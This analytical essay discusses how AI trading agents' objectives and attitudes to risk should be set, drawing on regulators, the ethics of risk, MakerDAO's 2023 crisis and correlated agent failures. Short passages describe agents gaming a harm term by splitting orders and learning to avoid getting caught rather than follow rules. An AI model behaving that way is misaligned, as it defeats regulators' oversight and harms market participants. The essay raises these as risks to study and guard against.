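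Hall asked firms to train such agents extensively, including on inputs designed to make them fail, because a tiny change in prices might flip a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". He also wanted firms to train agents to follow the regulators' rule book, and cited a possible method from a 2022 paper in which the AI developer Anthropic trained a model to follow a written "constitution". Regulators or trading venues could require Flo's constitution to include their rules. But Hall doubted that they needed to, since managers already answer for compliance, and he thought each firm would have to fit the rules to its own models. Firms would have to keep training their agents, because networks can forget earlier training and regulators may find that an agent has misread their intent.

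Hall wanted firms to test more than whether an agent makes money. They would put it in a simulated market with other agents and look for hidden tendencies to amplify a shock. They would repeat the tests, since agents that learn from one another can change. They would also try to determine whether the agent respects the rules or has only learned to avoid getting caught. Hall also asked for constant monitoring of the agent's output and for tightly monitored risk and stop-loss limits, which force a sale after a given loss. He thought it might be safer to use deep learning only to find trading signals and leave the trading to simpler, more predictable programs.

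The limits Hall asked for can cause the problem he fears. He warned that firms with similar stop-loss practices may all sell together. If each of the hundred funds follows the earlier rule against more than a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 or more, every agent must sell, even if its owners are risk-neutral, and every fund is certain to lose 12.

Rules against market abuse forbid traders from manipulating prices, so they could restrain Flo. But they don't stop a fund from selling because its owners are cautious, since that isn't manipulation. A hundred agents could therefore all obey the rules and still end with 88 each.

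In June 2026, Sarah Breeden addressed that gap by asking whether agents' objective functions could include public policy objectives. She linked the question to simulation work that the Bank of England is doing with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The first step is to identify which features of an agent's design could cause herding. The project could then look at remedies, such as including a public aim in the agent's objective, making markets more resilient or halting trading across the market. Breeden argued that regulators must ask both whether firms can use models well and whether the system can observe and contain the results.

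She didn't say which public aim she had in mind, and an agent's actions would depend on it. An agent told to limit the fall in bond prices would hold its bonds, while one told to keep the market trading might have to buy when it would otherwise do nothing.

In 2024 Hall said he was describing future risks, not anything he saw in the market. The journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Hall's warning about trading agents, which Jakubowski reported, came in November 2026. That month the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's body for system-wide risks, examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

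Most official requests still concern information and accountability. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more extensive testing of models before and after release and better incident reporting, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. The FCA isn't asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). It plans a framework for agents in finance that covers their identity, delegated authority, accountability and transactions. That list doesn't include the ranking of aims in a crisis.

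There may still be time to add it. Legal 500 also reports a Bank and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

### What stability mandates allow

An official who wants agents to serve the public also needs a public mandate. In *Getting the right directions*, Alan Taylor describes central-bank mandates as a way to align a specialised institution with the aims society cares about. UK law gives the Bank of England the objective of protecting and enhancing the stability of the financial system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee must identify, monitor and act against risks to the whole system. Its secondary task is to support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment.

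That mandate does not require the committee to keep bond prices up. Hall noted that market instability differs from financial instability but can cause it. If the hundred funds lose 12 each but payments and lending continue, their owners have lost money but the financial system has remained stable. The authority's claim is stronger if those losses would cause banks to fail or stop companies from borrowing.

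The committee's powers are also narrower than its objective. It can direct the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, to apply measures from a list that the Treasury draws up and Parliament approves. The list includes capital requirements and limits on mortgage lending, but not the objectives of trading programs. A direction can apply to a class of firms but not to a single firm. The committee can also recommend other measures, and the two regulators must comply or explain why they won't. Hall told MPs that the Bank would usually raise a concern with the firms first and with regulators afterwards.

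The FCA can write rules for the firms it authorises and impose requirements on individual firms. It could probably force a firm to redesign a dangerous agent or stop using it. It is much less clear whether the FCA could require an agent to give up some of a client's return to protect the market, because the FCA also has a statutory objective to protect consumers.

The closest existing rule is in the EU's regulation of algorithmic trading, on which the UK based its own. Firms must test that their algorithms won't contribute to disorderly trading and will keep working in stressed markets. This protects people who are not the firm's clients by ruling out some behaviour, but it doesn't regulate the algorithm's goal.

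American law is similar. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that identifies and responds to threats to financial stability. The council can recommend stricter standards and place some large nonbank financial firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision. None of these mandates expressly lets an authority write a private agent's objective, though several give it power over the firm that writes it.

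### A limit, an added term or an order

An authority could claim only the right to set an outer limit on what agents do. Suppose no fund may sell more than 30% of its bonds in a day, and that every fund selling 30% affects the market as much as 30% of funds selling everything. Agents for owners with a g of 5 would still sell as much as the cap allowed, leaving each fund with a mix of cash and bonds that those owners value at about 93, compared with 88 without the cap. Risk-neutral funds would do better still, because the cap keeps total sales below their 40% tipping point and they would have no reason to sell.

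The authority gets most of the benefit without knowing anyone's g, and clients remain free to choose their risk within the cap. But the cap only delays sales, because the agents can sell again the next day. A fund whose owners withdraw more than 30% may also run out of cash, so owners who know this have a reason to withdraw early.

The authority could make a stronger claim by adding a term to the agent's objective, which is what Breeden asked about. It would set m, the weight that the agent puts on harm to others. When everyone else is selling, that harm is 8, and selling gives an owner with a g of 5 an advantage of just under 2. A weight of 0.25 is therefore enough to make the agent hold, so the authority would only have to ask agents to value strangers' money a quarter as highly as their clients'.

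The 8 is hard to measure because it depends on how many other funds are selling, which no single agent can see. The authority could estimate it from the whole market's positions and publish a figure, but errors in that figure would then affect every agent's decisions. Agents might also game the term. Hall warned that an AI system pursues whatever measure its reward contains, even when that measure is only a stand-in for the real goal. If the term counted the price fall in the minute after each order, an agent could split its sale into small pieces, improve its score and do the same damage by the end of the day.

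A term added to the agent's objective is harder for clients to see than a fee on sales. The fee would appear in the fund's accounts, while a weight of 0.25 in a program would show up only as trades the agent didn't make. A firm that used such a term would need to state it in the mandate before anyone invested.

The authority's most demanding claim is the power to order every agent to hold. In the example, this gives owners with a g of 5 the full 95.9, but it requires the official giving the order to know that the sell-off is a panic. Suppose the companies behind the bonds really are failing, so the chance of the bad case is 90% regardless of who sells. If the funds obey, they keep 86.5 on average, whereas selling would have given them 88.

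The order therefore saves each fund 9 on average in a panic and costs it 1.5 if the bad news is real. On those figures, officials should give the order whenever they see more than a one-in-seven chance of a panic. Such a low threshold would tempt them to intervene often. At exactly one in seven, six out of seven orders would be mistakes, and the people who had asked to sell would be right to resent them.

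An authority can sometimes direct an autonomous agent by stopping it. In September 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported a demand for such a power. An agent halted in the middle of a sell-off keeps its bonds, so for the fund's owners a halt has much the same effect as an order to hold.

### Duties to clients

Firms must serve their clients, and an agent that holds its assets for the market's sake seems to break that duty. If only one firm holds, it does break it, because the firm's clients could have had 96 by selling and instead get a gamble they value at 95.9, or at 86 if everyone else sells.

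If a rule binds every fund, no client can get 96 while the rest hold. The realistic alternatives are then 88 for everyone or a gamble worth 95.9 to everyone, and the gamble serves clients better. The rule would also protect a firm from the complaint that it had sacrificed its clients.

But few authorities govern a whole market. Suppose a national regulator can bind 40 of the hundred funds, and the other 60, based abroad, sell. With a g of 5, owners in the bound funds have holdings worth about 89 to them, slightly more than the 88 they would get if everyone sold. Owners in the foreign funds get about 91, partly because the bound funds held back. If the regulator can bind fewer than about a quarter of the funds, the clients it covers are worse off than with no rule. A regulator with so small a share of the market would need its foreign counterparts to agree before it could justify the rule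 to those clients.

Some owners will also lose under a limit on selling that helps most of them. A pensioner who needs cash this week can't wait to see whether prices recover, and a fund in the same position may need an exemption. Exemptions let some selling continue, so the authority has to ration them by choosing among clients it doesn't know.

### Officials whom nobody elected

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should hand a task to independent officials only if they can state its goal clearly and the public's preferences about it are reasonably settled. The officials should not have to make large choices about society's values or about who gains and loses. Tucker also wants legislators to think in advance about what officials may do in an emergency, so that officials don't invent their powers under pressure.

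The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee consists of the governor, four deputy governors, a Bank executive director, the chief executive of the FCA and five external members (*Financial Stability Report*, July 2026). None of them is elected, and the Treasury's representative attends without a vote. Such a committee can claim expertise in judging whether a wave of selling threatens the banks, but it has no special claim to decide whether pensioners should carry a risk so that companies can keep borrowing.

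The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a session on 14 July at which MPs put 75 numbered questions to Bailey and three of his colleagues. Parliamentary scrutiny of this kind can change future policy and damage officials' reputations, but it can't compensate the owners of a fund that obeyed an order in March and lost money.

In January 2026 the same MPs reported that the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank and the FCA exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Officials can fairly reply to Tucker that inaction also distributes losses, since whoever sells first gets the best price. But pressure from MPs to do more about AI is not an instruction to put either bond issuers or savers first.

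Tucker's tests favour a sales cap over an order, because Parliament could debate the cap and the officials who applied it would have less freedom to choose winners. The weight an agent puts on other people's losses is a value judgement, though it looks like a technical setting. If agents are to use such a weight, legislators should at least approve its range, much as they now approve the committee's list of measures.

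### Moral hazard and uniform agents

Protection from losses can make people careless. Suppose a fund can keep a tenth of its assets in cash, which costs it 0.1% of its assets a year in lost yield, and a sell-off comes once a decade. If every fund sells, bonds lose 12% on average, so the cash avoids a loss of 1.2% of assets, or 0.12% a year, and is worth keeping. If the authority makes every fund hold its bonds, the average loss falls to 3%. The cash then saves only 0.03% a year, so the fund stops keeping it and has less available when investors ask for their money back.

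This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else reduces the potential losses. The usual remedy is a second rule, here a minimum amount of cash, and each such rule takes more of the decision away from clients and firms. An order to hold creates less moral hazard than a public promise to buy the bonds, because the fund's owners still lose 15 in the bad case and so have some reason to care what their agent buys.

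An official objective could also make agents behave more alike. Hall thought AI trading might make the market more diverse at first, but expected traders' behaviour to become more correlated eventually, as firms converged on whichever model worked best. A single public objective, with one formula and one trigger, would add to that correlation. If a duty to hold assets began when a stress index reached 5, agents with cautious clients would try to sell at 4.9, and those that didn't sell in time would sell together once the duty ended.

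If all hundred funds obey an instruction to hold and none will buy, an investor who has to sell can't find a price, and a market without trading isn't stable in the sense that matters to a central bank. An authority would do better to limit the harm agents cause than to prescribe the same action for all of them. This is consistent with Hall's view that each firm should fit the rules to its own models, and with his suggestion that agents might respond differently if they used different data and time horizons. A fund with spare cash could then buy at 92 from one that had to meet withdrawals.

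## The claim of the people who bear the risk

A rule that sets when all hundred bond funds may sell also affects people who own no part of them. If the companies that issued the bonds can't borrow, they may lay off staff, and banks that lose money on the bonds may stop lending to shops and home buyers. The people who lose jobs or credit didn't choose the funds or sign their mandates. Their claim is that neither owners nor officials may set an agent's crisis objective without them.

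*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* lists four parties to alignment: AI systems, their users, their developers and society at large. Its three papers deal with users, developers and methods of calibration, but leave open what an agent owes to the rest of society.

### Why imposing a risk needs a reason

Suppose a fund's sale gives a worker a 10% chance of losing her job, but she keeps it. The philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that whoever imposes such a risk still owes her a justification, because exposing someone to a risk takes away safe options even when no harm follows. If she took out a mortgage that month, the sale turned a safe choice into a dangerous one.

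Yet almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive or lend. Robert Nozick was the first to discuss this problem for theories of moral rights, according to a project description from Stockholm University. Asking everyone for consent wouldn't solve it, because if 1,000 people each independently had a 99% chance of agreeing to a risk, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in 23,000.

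In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The worker's exposure may meet that condition in ordinary years, when bond markets let her employer borrow cheaply. It doesn't meet the condition if owners keep the gains from those years while people like her take the losses in every crisis. On Hansson's view, unemployment insurance could therefore help justify a crisis objective even though it doesn't change the agent.

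### Prospects and outcomes

Suppose a crisis objective will put ten of a hundred workers out of work, and nobody can tell which ten. Ex ante, or before the event, each worker has a 10% chance of losing their job, and all hundred might accept that risk in return for cheaper credit. Judged ex post, or by how things turn out, the policy needs a justification that the ten can accept after losing their jobs, and the fact that they had a 90% chance of keeping them may not be enough.

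An agent that maximises expected utility may ignore how risk is shared. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* gives the example of two people, one of whom will suffer a harm that nobody can prevent. Most people think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick the victim, but the expected harm is the same, so the agent would rank the two options equally. Likewise, a lending agent that stopped lending to the same town in every crisis could score as well as one that spread the cuts around. The designer would have to add fairness to the objective.

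Anyone who judges prospects also has to decide how cautious to be. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reports a proposal by Tobey Scharding, who thinks honouring every individual's attitude to risk would be unworkable. She would call a public risk justifiable if someone with the population's average attitude would accept it. That could leave cautious people exposed to risks they would have refused.

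### Choosing for a stranger

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) defends a more cautious rule. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice would help a little or not at all. A person could reasonably choose either for themselves. But Buchak thinks that someone choosing for the acquaintance, without knowing their attitude to risk, should choose ice unless a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

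Buchak draws the Risk Principle from such cases. When choosing for someone else, we should choose as they would if we know their attitude to risk, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak thinks this default holds even if most people would take the risk, as long as a sizeable minority would refuse it. Tastes are different, because someone buying ice cream for a stranger can sensibly go by what most people like.

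Buchak measures caution by how much weight a person gives to gains that come only in the better cases. Holding the bonds guarantees at least 85 and adds 15 with a probability of 80%. A cautious person might square the probability and multiply the 15 by 0.64 instead of 0.8. Holding is then worth 94.6 to them rather than 97, so they would sell for 96. Buchak uses squaring as an illustration and doesn't set an exact limit on reasonable caution.

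She then extends the rule from one stranger to a whole society. Like John Harsanyi and John Rawls, she asks which policy people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know who they will be. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone and had them maximise average welfare, which leads to utilitarianism. Rawls thought they couldn't assign probabilities and should make the worst position as good as possible. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but gives everyone the cautious attitude to risk that we owe to strangers. They would count the interests of the worse off more heavily without ignoring anyone else's.

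Suppose a crisis objective affects 90 fund owners and ten workers, and we can score each person's well-being from 0 to 100. If agents protect the owners, each owner ends at 96 and each worker, having lost their job, ends at 40. If agents keep credit flowing, each owner ends at 90 and each worker at 80.

| Rule | Score if agents protect owners | Score if agents keep credit flowing | Largest loss per owner that would be worth accepting |
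|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi (average) | 90.4 | 89.0 | 4.4 |
| Buchak (squared weights) | 85.4 | 88.1 | 9.4 |
| Rawls (worst off only) | 40 | 80 | 56 |

Each owner loses 6, so the average favours the owners, while Buchak's rule and Rawls's favour the workers. Buchak's rule also separates two decisions that an agent's objective can easily mix. Owners may take any reasonable risk with their own money, because they are the ones who gain or lose. A client's g can therefore guide the trade-off between the client's own good and bad outcomes, but it can't determine how much a worker should lose for the client's benefit.

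The rule doesn't favour outsiders as such. If the fund's owners are poor pensioners and the people at risk of losing their jobs are well-paid engineers with savings, the extra weight goes to the owners.

### Objections to Buchak's rule

Too much caution can also hurt people, and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* objects that Buchak doesn't explain why nobody could fault a cautious choice. She does offer a reason, that someone who ends up badly off can demand a stronger justification than someone who missed a gain. This is plausible in the shoulder case, but less so when every option is bad. Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that a gamble is easier to justify when the person it is taken for has only bad options. A worker whose employer will almost certainly close without a loan might want a lending agent to take the risk of lending.

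The people at risk may also want less caution in a standing policy than in a single decision, just as a client who refuses one favourable coin toss may accept a hundred. Thoma describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Someone who didn't know which of 100 such emergencies they would be in would prefer a policy of always gambling, which saves about 150 people instead of 100. This reasoning works only if the emergencies, like the coin tosses, are independent, but failures in a financial crisis are linked.

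*Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) describes a different problem, raised by Andreas Mogensen. Buchak defends her principle by appealing to what we can justify to each individual, but that appeal is in tension with a theory that adds up everyone's good. If keeping credit flowing made each owner in the table lose 10 instead of 6, Buchak's rule would let the ten workers lose their jobs. The workers could fairly ask how ninety smaller losses justify their larger one.

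The most serious criticism is in Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020). Buchak compares policies whose results are known, but nobody knows in advance how a crisis objective will turn out. Nebel imagines two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cat 32, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 24 |
| B | Cat 24, Dan 32 | Cat 56, Dan 32 |
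| C | Cat 52, Dan 24 | Cat 24, Dan 52 |

Someone behind the veil could be Cat or Dan in either state, so they consider four equally likely results. With squared weights, C scores 31 and A and B each score 30, so they choose C. But C is sure to turn out worse than A, because A's distribution scores 32 to C's 31 in both states on Buchak's own rule. Cat and Dan would also both prefer B to C, because B is worth 32 to each of them and C only 31.

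Nebel shows that the problem doesn't depend on these particular weights. Scoring the outcomes first and then allowing for risk can override everyone's preferences, while scoring each person's prospects first can select an option that is worse in every state. Standard egalitarian theories face a similar conflict, so a designer can't avoid it just by rejecting Buchak's view.

In her later paper *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) again sets lotteries aside. She accepts that a complete theory must deal with risky prospects but considers the ranking of outcomes that are certain more fundamental. Starting there is reasonable for a philosopher, but it doesn't answer Nebel or tell a designer what to do. In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for another person and distributing benefits between people are closely connected problems, and proposed a framework for both.

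Buchak has a fuller reply to Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat separate people as if they were one. She says people may trade their own good and bad outcomes against each other as they like, but nobody may trade one person's outcomes against another's on the same terms. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points out that her defence relies on people reasoning as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Buchak adopts that assumption without arguing for it, as a way of giving everyone's interests equal weight.

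The veil of ignorance is therefore more useful for checking a crisis objective than for deriving one. Officials can use it to spot an objective that ignores the people who would be worst off, but they shouldn't use it to reject an option that everyone affected prefers.

### Legislation, panels and consultations

Buchak's argument is about how officials should act for people they haven't asked, but it doesn't give those people a say. A parliament can tax the winners to compensate the losers, and it gives people without savings an indirect say because their votes count the same as fund owners'. But elections combine hundreds of issues, and few voters will choose a candidate because of the candidate's views on how a bond fund should behave in a sell-off.

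A citizens' panel drawn by lot could spend several days on risk preferences and crisis objectives alone. Its members would be behind something like a real veil of ignorance, since few of them would know whether they will lose their jobs in the next crisis. But the panel has to be large enough to include people from affected groups. If a tenth of the population works for companies that depend on the bond market, a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them, compared with about 0.5% for a panel of 50.

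Organisers also need to decide how to use the answers. A majority vote would show what most members would risk, but under the Risk Principle it can't justify a risk that a sizeable minority could reasonably refuse. Buchak notes that using the typical or median attitude behind the veil would give extra weight to the very best off as well as the very worst off. A panel would do better to look for the largest loss that its most cautious reasonable members could accept, and to record their reasons.

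In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. This shows that developers can use public input to train a model. But people who agree that an AI system should be fair may still disagree about whether savers should lose 6 points so that workers can keep their jobs, and an American sample can't represent people elsewhere who would bear losses from the same model.

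### A vote during a run

Decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain lend and trade without a bank, is a test of voting under stress. MakerDAO ran one of the largest such programs. It issued DAI, a digital coin meant to be worth a dollar, and holders of another token, MKR, voted on the program's risk limits.

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed while holding part of the reserves behind USDC, another dollar coin. USDC's issuer, Circle, stopped redeeming coins over the weekend. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the halt added to the selling pressure that pushed USDC below a dollar, and Circle's promise to cover any shortfall didn't restore the price. The Block's *MakerDAO launches emergency proposal to limit USDC exposure* reported that USDC made up 54.5% of DAI's backing and that DAI fell to 93 cents.

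Maker's rules made the problem worse for its own reserves. The program let anyone exchange USDC for DAI one for one without a fee, so people could hand it their doubtful coins and walk away with DAI. On Saturday 11 March its Risk Core Unit, a team of specialists, put an emergency package to the token holders. MakerDAO's *Emergency Parameter Changes* (2023) sets out the main terms:

| Setting | Before | After |
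|---|---|---|
| Fee for exchanging USDC for DAI | 0% | 1% |
| Limit on new DAI issued for USDC | 950 million | 250 million |
| Ceiling on DAI issued for USDP, another dollar coin | 450 million | 1 billion |
| Combined ceiling on DAI issued against four pools containing USDC | 350 million | 0 |
| Delay before approved changes take effect | 48 hours | 16 hours |

The lower limit probably mattered more than the fee. With DAI at 93 cents, someone who paid the 1% fee still made a profit whenever USDC traded below about 92 cents.

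The holders approved the package the same day, but most of it took effect only at 16:14 UTC on Monday, according to Unchained (2023). Even the cut in the delay had to wait 48 hours. Only the change that ended Maker's lending through two other protocols, Aave and Compound, needed no delay. On Sunday evening, before the rest took effect, the US authorities announced that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would get all their money back. The delay, a safeguard against hasty or hostile votes, therefore kept most of the package from taking effect during the worst of the run.

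Three days after the first vote, the holders considered a breaker to let them immediately stop new DAI issuance against certain coins, as MakerDAO's *Emergency PSM Changes* (2023) explains. The same proposal corrected a side effect of the earlier changes that could have made the program hit its overall debt ceiling by accident. On 23 March, holders reversed the emergency measures and kept USDC as the main reserve, although some worried about relying on it so heavily, according to CoinDesk's *Stablecoin Issuer MakerDAO Votes to Retain USDC as Primary Reserve* (2023).

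It is unclear how many people made these decisions. NewsBTC's *How MakerDAO intervened saving DAI from depegging* (2023) gives 88,767 "supporters" for the emergency package, but that is probably a count of tokens, since Maker weighted votes by tokens held. Blockworks' *MakerDAO Sticks with USDC Reserve Despite Calls for Diversification* reports that more than 93,000 tokens, or 79% of the total, were cast for USDC in the vote of 23 March, which implies a total of about 118,000. Roughly a million tokens existed, so turnout was about 12%, and anyone who controlled 6% of all tokens could have decided the result alone.

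People who held DAI were also at risk, but owning it gave them no vote. Someone who needed cash that weekend and sold 1,000 DAI at 93 cents lost $70. MKR holders, who could vote, had money at stake too, because Maker would cover a shortfall by selling new MKR, which would dilute their holdings. But their interest was in protecting the reserves, while DAI holders wanted to be able to get a dollar for each DAI that day.

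Those interests conflicted in an earlier crisis. On 12 March 2020 the price of ether, Maker's main collateral at the time, fell by more than 40%. The program auctioned collateral that no longer covered borrowers' loans, but the network was so congested that some bidders won with offers of zero. Borrowers lost about $8 million. Later that year the token holders, who would have had to pay, voted against compensating them.

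### Delegating the decision

Full votes are too slow for many changes, so some protocols delegate those decisions. By 2025 Aave had let outside risk firms adjust certain limits within fixed bounds without a new vote. On Morpho, another lending protocol, specialists called curators choose which loans a pool's deposits will fund. Delegation is much faster than voting, and a Morpho depositor can pick a curator whose caution suits them.

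Delegation doesn't give the people affected more control. In November 2025 Stream Finance, a crypto investment firm, disclosed that an outside manager had lost about $93 million. Stream's own coin collapsed, and losses spread to depositors in pools whose curators had accepted it as collateral. The depositors had chosen their curators, but many had probably never heard of Stream's manager. A curator who had to take the first losses on a pool would have more reason to check such exposures.

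Maker's 48-hour delay on changes was useless against a weekend run, but in calmer times it let users withdraw before a change took effect. A worker whose employer depends on the bond market has no deposit to withdraw. Neither a delay nor a choice of curator protects her, so she needs limits on the losses an agent may impose, or a right to compensation, to be in place before the crisis begins.

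## From one cautious agent to a stable market

If a hundred agents sold bonds on the same day, all within their individual loss limits, those limits would do little for a worker whose employer depends on the bond market. Anyone who sets an agent's risk preference therefore has to decide whether to judge its choices one at a time or as part of a larger total. They also need evidence on whether individually prudent agents produce a stable market.

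### Judging choices singly or together

Thoma calls an artificial agent a moral proxy when it makes decisions on behalf of a person or institution. Her moral proxy problem is that designers often haven't settled whom the agent stands in for. It might represent an individual, such as the user or the human trader it replaces, or someone who controls many such systems at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

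Engineers usually build an agent to maximise its average score on an objective function. They can make it cautious about money by having the score rise more slowly as wealth grows, but the agent is still risk-neutral about the score itself. If the objective function captures everything the agent's owner values, the agent has to take any gamble that raises its average score, however badly the gamble could end.

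Thoma doubts that rationality or morality requires risk neutrality. In her rescue-centre example, a team can save one person for certain or take a chance of saving three. All lives count equally, so saving three people counts three times as much as saving one. A risk-neutral agent would take the gamble even with a 34% chance of success, because that saves 1.02 people on average. Thoma sees nothing wrong with a human coordinator who saves the one person instead. An agent that represents the coordinator should be able to make the same choice. Where reasonable people differ, users could choose their own risk setting.

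A system's designer decides how it will act in many emergencies at once. Suppose it faces 100 unrelated emergencies, and gambling has a 50% chance of success in each. Thoma puts the chance that always gambling saves fewer people than always playing safe below 0.5%. She also considers a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, with only about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250, while changing lanes kills 200 on average. Thoma concludes that a designer who controls enough of these decisions should make the agent risk-neutral in each one.

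The number of decisions needed for gambling to reliably beat the safe policy depends on the gamble. With a 34% chance of saving three, a policy of always gambling has a 46% chance of doing worse than the safe policy over 100 emergencies. It would take about 27,000 emergencies to bring that chance down to 1%. In the bond-fund example, holding the bonds saves 1 on average compared with selling, with a standard deviation of 6, so about 200 independent funds would be enough to reach the same 1%.

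Thoma finds problems with both options. If agents represent individuals, their caution almost certainly makes the overall outcome worse. If they represent designers or regulators, those people impose an attitude to risk on decisions that individuals used to make for themselves and about which reasonable people disagree. Designers control the overall outcome, which is a reason to judge their choices by it. Luck is another reason to look beyond the individual user, since two people may use identical cars in identical ways and only one of them may meet a stumbling pedestrian.

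A designer can't avoid the problem by saying that the agent represents everyone, because the two standpoints can require different programs. Thoma thinks this also makes shared responsibility harder to defend. Suppose a developer builds every bond-fund agent to hold because holding pays across all funds. It seems unfair to blame a manager whose fund loses 15 if that manager, considering only that fund, would have sold.

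### A hundred bond funds

Suppose 100 funds each hold bonds with the odds in the example, and assume for now that no fund's choice affects another's. Each fund loses 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Across n funds, the standard deviation of the average loss is

6 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two funds' losses. If the losses are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation falls to 0.6. The average loss then exceeds 4, the cost of selling, only about 6% of the time. A regulator who cared only about the total would want every agent to hold, even if every owner would rather sell.

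Correlation weakens that argument. The table assumes that, with probability ρ, a single draw decides the result for every fund, and that otherwise each fund gets its own draw.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of average loss, 100 funds | Chance that average loss exceeds 4, 100 funds | Average loss in worst 10% of cases, 100 funds | Average loss in worst 10% of cases, 10,000 funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
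| 0 | 0.6 | 6% | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 7% | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 13% | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 20% | 15 | 15 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation stays near 4.3, and adding more funds would never bring it below 4.2. At a correlation of 1, the hundred funds act like one fund a hundred times as large, and a regulator has as much reason to be cautious as an owner deciding alone.

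Thoma's examples assume independent risks, so her argument supports risk neutrality much more strongly for a firm whose agents make thousands of small, unrelated loans than for one whose agents all hold similar bonds during a sell-off. Even small loans can stop being independent, because borrowers who default for separate reasons in a good year may default together in a recession.

A good total doesn't compensate the owners who lose, either. If 20 of the 100 funds lose 15, their owners gain nothing from the recovery of the other 80. A firm could change this by letting each owner hold a hundredth of every fund. An owner whose risk aversion, g, is 10 values holding one fund's bonds at 94.5, so would sell them for 96. The same owner values a share in the pool at 97.0 if the funds' losses are independent, so would want every agent to hold. In that case, pooling removes the conflict between owner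 and designer without overruling anyone's attitude to risk. But if the losses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is worth only 95.7 and the owner would want to sell again.

A regulator who is cautious about the total shouldn't conclude that each agent ought to sell. When sales push down prices, as in the earlier example where every fund ended with 88, each agent's caution can help cause the loss that everyone wanted to avoid. Thoma distinguishes these cases from her own. When one agent's result depends on what the others do, she thinks individuals may well endorse a common rule that leaves each of them better off, so individuals and the regulator could favor the same program.

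### Many agents on one model

Funds that own entirely different bonds can still lose money together if the same model manages them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by Federal Reserve employees in a personal capacity, finds that building a fleet of agents on one foundation model puts a floor under expected shortfall, however many agents join. The table above shows the same pattern. When losses are independent, going from 100 funds to 10,000 cuts the average loss in the worst tenth of cases from 4.1 to 3.1, but at a correlation of 0.5 it stays at 15.

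When funds use several models instead of one, faults are more frequent but each usually affects fewer funds. Suppose each model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs every fund using it 15. If all hundred funds use one model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all lose 15. If they divide evenly among five models whose faults are independent, each fund's expected loss is still 0.15 a year. Faults will occur in about 5% of years instead of 1%, but they will usually hit only 20 funds, and the other 80 may be able to buy what those 20 have to sell.

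Five models from five companies might not fail independently if they were trained on overlapping data, so counting suppliers could exaggerate how diverse the market is. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned about traders who rely on a small group of such models, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond to one another. Suppose 10% of funds would sell on their own judgement, and each fund that sells leads b others to follow, on average. Total selling settles at 10% / (1 − b) of funds. If agents copy one another more under stress, so that b rises from 0.5 to 0.8, selling rises from 20% to 50% of funds without any new bad news about the bonds. Nagaraj and Lee find that such rising deference can make a fleet behave as if it had suffered a common shock when it hasn't.

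The paper recommends limiting dependence on any single foundation model in advance, because monitoring and later detection can't remove the floor. This advice is sound if agents on the same model do fail together, but the paper can't show how often that happens because it is preliminary and uses illustrative numbers. Some evidence from experiments with simulated investors complicates the idea that agents on the same model will make the same decision.

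### Investors that learn to run

Anand and colleagues had autonomous AI investors decide whether to redeem their shares in a simulated mutual fund. They varied the strength of economic conditions, which determined how likely the fund was to default. The fund was insolvent whatever the investors did if conditions were weak enough, and it could survive even if everyone redeemed if conditions were strong enough. Between those levels, an investor did best by doing what the others did.

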